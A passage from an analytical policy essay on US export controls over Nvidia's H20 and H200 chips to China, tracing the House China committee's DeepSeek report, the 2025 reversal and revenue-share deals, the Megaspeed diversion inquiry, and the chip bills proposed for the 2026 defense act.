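On 16 April, a week after the notice and a day after Nvidia disclosed it, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). In the report's summary, the committee concluded that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, manipulated answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, and had very likely unlawfully copied the abilities of American models. Its fourth finding was that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export" to China.

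By 16 April both the H800 and the H20 needed a license. Because the finding includes the word "currently", it could be true even if DeepSeek had bought every chip lawfully before the rules changed. The committee also said DeepSeek might have circumvented the controls.

The committee relied on SemiAnalysis for the number of chips. The committee wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and had ordered thousands more H20s, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2025). The total apparently adds 10,000 older A100s to the 50,000 Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis had estimated in January, so it gave little new support to the January claim about H20s.

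The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further, saying DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". Having access to chips is different from using them to develop a model, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of them. Under the heading "Corporate Complicity", Moolenaar's release also accused Huang of ordering a modified chip to exploit loopholes after October 2023. The Democrats left out that accusation in their own version, House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), but kept the figure of 60,000.

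The committee recommended expanding export controls and enforcing them better, with more money for BIS and incentives for people who report violations, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, adds that the incentives would include payments and legal protection for whistleblowers. The committee repeated its January proposal to keep Chinese AI models out of federal purchasing. It also wanted the government to prepare in case the controls failed, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. It asked the Commerce Department to track companies such as DeepSeek earlier in their development. The recommendations were more cautious about export controls than the two lawmakers had been in January.

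Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia that day, giving it until 30 April to answer. They asked for a list of customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek. They focused particularly on Malaysia and Singapore. FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) notes that they cited the arrest in Singapore of three people accused of selling advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Customer records could provide the evidence that their January argument about Singapore had lacked.

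Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that products billed to Singapore went to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, "not to China". That answered the argument about revenue, but Nvidia could not vouch for what buyers did with the chips afterward.

Three months later, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) said that the April "ban" on H20 exports "closely followed the release of the Committee's report". In fact, the government notified Nvidia seven days before the committee published the report, and Nvidia disclosed the notice one day before publication. Moolenaar's own release of 16 April also described a process already under way, saying that the administration "is working to close this loophole".

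The committee could still have influenced the decision privately, since it had spent weeks investigating DeepSeek and may have shared its findings with BIS or the White House before 9 April. But neither the April releases nor Moolenaar's July letter mentions such a briefing, though by July he had good reason to remind Lutnick of one. He wrote there only that he had "strongly supported" the decision. Without evidence of earlier contact, there is no basis for crediting the report with the notice, and the January letter can be given only a small share of the credit at most.

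### The cost to Nvidia

When Nvidia disclosed the license requirement on 15 April, it warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. On 28 May it reported a charge of $4.5 billion for H20s it could no longer expect to sell and supplies it had committed to buy. Without the charge, its adjusted gross margin for the quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%.

Nvidia also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next one. Together with the $4.6 billion already sold, this comes to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of orders The Information had reported. If Nvidia's forecast reflected those orders, the license requirement stopped about two-thirds of them.

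Nvidia could still apply for licenses, but the requirement worked as a ban that spring because Nvidia stopped shipping H20s and planned for no revenue from them. After the restriction, Huang went to China to see customers, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to FDD. Nvidia could afford the loss, since its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier, and H20s had accounted for about a tenth of it. But the prospect of losing $8 billion every quarter gave Huang a strong reason to seek a reversal.

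## The July 2025 reversal and its aftermath to December 2026

On 14 July 2025, three months after the license requirement had stopped H20 shipments, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip in China again and that the US government had assured it that the licenses would be granted. The requirement stayed in force but would no longer work as a ban, because BIS now intended to approve applications.

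Nvidia announced the reversal in a post about Jensen Huang's recent meetings with Trump and other policymakers in Washington. Huang had argued for months that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and administration officials now argued much the same. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to stay hooked on American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as something to bargain with in the trade talks.

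The H20 was weak compared with Nvidia's newest products. Its best feature was its memory bandwidth, but at 4 terabytes a second this was still only half that of the B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200. The argument about dependence had some merit, because AI developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips and moving it to Huawei's takes a lot of work. But it held only if the Chinese government let its companies stay dependent.

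The trade argument is hard to reconcile with the reason the government gave in April, which was the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. A deal on magnets did not reduce that risk. ARI had argued in April that limiting chip exports would give the administration leverage. It did, but the administration could use that leverage only by giving up the restriction.

### Moolenaar's letter of 18 July

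Moolenaar objected four days later in a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Krishnamoorthi, who had co-signed the January letter, did not sign this one. Moolenaar mainly argued that officials should compare the H20 with what Chinese buyers could get from Chinese manufacturers "at a relevant scale", instead of with other American chips.

Moolenaar cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, by then the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Bloomberg, Moolenaar's source, had reported that number as an upper limit. He compared it with the more than 14 million AI chips he expected American companies to deploy that year. He concluded that restricting the H20 was unlikely to send buyers to Chinese manufacturers, because they could not make enough chips to replace it.

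He also wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and its Chinese competitors could produce, which is only partly true. The figures below for Huawei's 910C come from an April 2025 analysis by SemiAnalysis.

| | H20 | Huawei 910C | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 780 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 12,480 | 15,824 |
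| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

On paper, the 910C does arithmetic more than five times as fast as the H20, while the H20 reads its memory 25% faster. If all 200,000 Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would have about four-fifths of the arithmetic speed of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025, but only about an eighth of the memory bandwidth. Moolenaar's argument is therefore strong for inference and much weaker for training. These figures probably overstate Huawei's performance, because its software is less mature. Many 910Cs also contained dies made by TSMC, so the figures overstate what China could produce alone.

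Moolenaar repeated the claim about DeepSeek in a stronger form, writing that H20s "directly enabled" the development of R1. He cited the committee's April report, which had added little evidence on that point.

Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for a briefing by 8 August on how many H20s would go to China, who would receive them, how the department would keep them from the Chinese military, and what had changed since it decided to restrict them. The last question was a good one because the trade argument had little to do with supercomputers.

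In a CNN interview broadcast on 13 July, Huang had already said that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. His broader case has hardly changed since. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

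Moolenaar agreed that American companies should build that infrastructure, but he worried about the models that would run on it. He wrote that with enough H20s, Chinese companies could develop powerful models and give them away, as DeepSeek had done with R1, until they became the global standard. Nvidia would benefit even if the world ran Chinese models on American hardware, the outcome Moolenaar feared, because it profits from its chips whoever made the model. Huang's point about the military also doesn't address this risk, since an army can download a finished model without owning the chips that trained it.

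### The revenue share and the rolling technical threshold

On 11 August 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20%. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed to the same terms for a similar chip.

The arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for license applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Moolenaar objected that the payment would give the government an incentive to license technology that improved China's AI. This was a fair criticism, because the government would earn more if BIS approved more chips, and the payment did not reduce any risk from them.

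In August, Moolenaar proposed a rolling technical threshold for chip sales to China, expanding on his July letter's suggestion of a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability. As the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* describes it, the United States would allow exports of chips marginally better than the best that China can make at scale, so the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. The United States would also aim to hold China's total AI computing to 10% of its own.

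Moolenaar had opposed the return of H20 sales a month earlier, but he now accepted the administration's argument that the United States should sell China some AI chips to keep it dependent on American hardware and software. He and Lutnick still disagreed about how good the chips should be and how many China should get.

The proposal's effect depends heavily on how "at scale" is defined. If the 910C counts as a chip China makes at scale, the H20 could arguably pass the test, because it is far slower than the 910C at arithmetic and only moderately faster at reading memory. Moolenaar can exclude the H20 only by treating 200,000 chips a year as too few to count. That is defensible when Chinese companies order more than a million H20s in three months, but BIS would need to set a numerical threshold.

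The 10% cap is the more important half of the plan, because limiting the quality of each chip does not limit how many are sold. It is also harder to apply. BIS would have to choose a measure of computing power, and 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. It would then have to estimate how much computing power China already has, including smuggled chips and perhaps those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

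### What happened to H20 sales

Nvidia got its licenses but sold almost no H20s under them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about keeping Chinese developers hooked had offended senior officials in Beijing.

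Fortune (2025) reported that the US government began issuing licenses in July and that a few Chinese customers had them by late August. Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. Fortune (2025) also reported that Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter, though chief financial officer Colette Kress said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in that quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded.

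In the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, Nvidia recorded about $50 million of H20 sales, 1% of the amount Kress had thought possible. At IFP's price of $12,000 per chip, that is roughly 4,000 chips. The government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million. Kress said that large orders never came, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

This fit neither side's argument well. The administration had expected sales to keep China dependent on American chips, but the Chinese government could see that danger too and could avoid it by steering buyers toward Chinese chips. Huang's point about the military also applied to companies, which had learned from the April notice how suddenly Washington could cut off supply. Moolenaar had warned that approval could send large volumes of H20s to China, which did not happen either. He had also doubted that a US restriction would push buyers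 toward Chinese chips, but this was never properly tested because Beijing began pushing them that way after the United States had, in practice, lifted its restriction.

The low sales do not prove that China no longer needed American chips. Its companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s a few months earlier and still needed computing power. Beijing had apparently decided to accept a temporary shortage to build up its own chipmakers. The H20 was also easy to turn down, and the United States next offered a much better chip.

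### The H200

In December 2025, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia sent the chips to China through the United States so that the government could collect the money as an import tariff. This avoided an open tax on exports, the obvious problem with the H20 arrangement.

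The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic and has 20% more memory bandwidth. Its total processing performance is more than three times the highest threshold in the 2023 export rules. The argument that the United States was selling China only a weak chip no longer applied, although Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

BIS put the policy into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second in memory bandwidth, if the exporter met conditions on security and supply. IFP had urged a limit on memory bandwidth before the H20 decision, but BIS set its limit well above the bandwidth of the H20 and the H200. Another condition limited shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Moolenaar's 10% cap applied instead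 to China's computing power from all sources and was far stricter.

On 29 January 2026, a year after the first letter, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about the Nvidia records on DeepSeek. The rule on H200 exports to China required certification that the chips would not be used for military purposes. Moolenaar wanted it rigorously enforced "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. He also asked the Commerce Department to clarify the rule so that banned users could not get the kind of access the Chinese military had gained from DeepSeek.

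That standard would be very hard to meet, because a company that publishes its model's weights cannot control who downloads them. It could not honestly certify that no military would ever benefit from its chips. Taken strictly, Moolenaar's reading would rule out sales to any Chinese laboratory that releases open models, turning a rule meant to permit exports into a near-ban without changing the thresholds.

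Beijing again held up the sales for months. By May 2026, BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than 10 Chinese companies, but China had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Kress told analysts that the licensed H200s had "yet to generate any revenue", as quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. In August, Nvidia again assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

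In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Kress, then interim chief executive, disclosed the figure on 17 November and said that shipments had already stopped, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the government's 25% share applied to all of these sales, it came to about $600 million.

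The sales were about half of what Nvidia had earned from H20s in the quarter when the April 2025 notice arrived, and only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported. But they show that some Chinese companies still wanted American chips when the chips were good enough and Beijing allowed them in, which suggests that the failure of H20 sales did not prove China no longer wanted them.

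Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. The day before, the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The timing suggests the halt was connected to the rule, but political pressure on Nvidia or a decision in Beijing could also explain it.

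### Megaspeed and the inquiry into diverted chips

The scandal concerned chips that may have reached China without a license. In a television interview quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), Moolenaar said that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had obtained more than $12 billion of high-end chips. He added that investigators were examining whether anyone had smuggled them into China. If a fifth of those chips went to China, their value would equal that of all the H200 sales Nvidia disclosed in November.

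Moolenaar also criticized the Commerce Department for going a year without updating its entity list, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive certain American goods without a license. He thought Megaspeed belonged on the list because it worked with Alibaba, which the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company.

The Megaspeed case supports the January 2025 letter's request for stricter licensing rules for Singapore better than Nvidia's billing figures did. In August 2025, Nvidia reported $10.1 billion in quarterly revenue from customers billed in Singapore and said US-based customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data center products. If that is right, billing records would have given little sign of a problem with a Singapore company.

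Members of the House questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026, and he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the senators (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export controls.

His written statement was more careful. He said he believed Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing this. Both statements are about what Nvidia and Huang believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating. He also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

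After the committee interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on 2 December, Moolenaar said that Teter's account of chip diversion and military use of Nvidia's chips had differed from Huang's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He also said that Teter could not answer questions about the alleged smuggling. This is Moolenaar's own summary of a closed interview. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, who reversed the H20 policy, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, so he may soon have to explain how his department handled such cases.

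### The bills in the defense act

Moolenaar used the affair to press for legislation. On 12 November he called for including export control bills in the annual defense act, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). He argued that companies need certainty and that policy should survive a change of administration. The H20 was an even better example of the problem, since the same administration had restricted the chip and then cleared it within about three months.

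Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, which makes it an attractive place for bills that might stall alone. It is no guarantee. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep a similar measure called the GAIN AI Act out of it. Three bills were in contention in 2026:

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
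| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; addresses remote use of chips abroad | Added to the Senate defense bill in July |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls | Among the measures moved into the defense bill in July |

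The provisions are mostly as Faisal summarized them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the Senate included the act in its NDAA. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) covered the July move and China's objections to it.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators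 needed. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and none of the three bills was law.

The Chip Security Act deals most directly with what Megaspeed allegedly did, but it would not work quickly. The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, which could be a "periodic" on-site audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Random inspections would be better.

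None of the three bills, as Faisal describes them, contains Moolenaar's rolling threshold or his 10% cap. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law the Trump administration's existing restriction on Blackwell chips. It would not ban the H200 or the much weaker H20. For advanced chips below the Blackwell class, BIS would still decide on licenses, but Congress would have 30 days to stop a sale.
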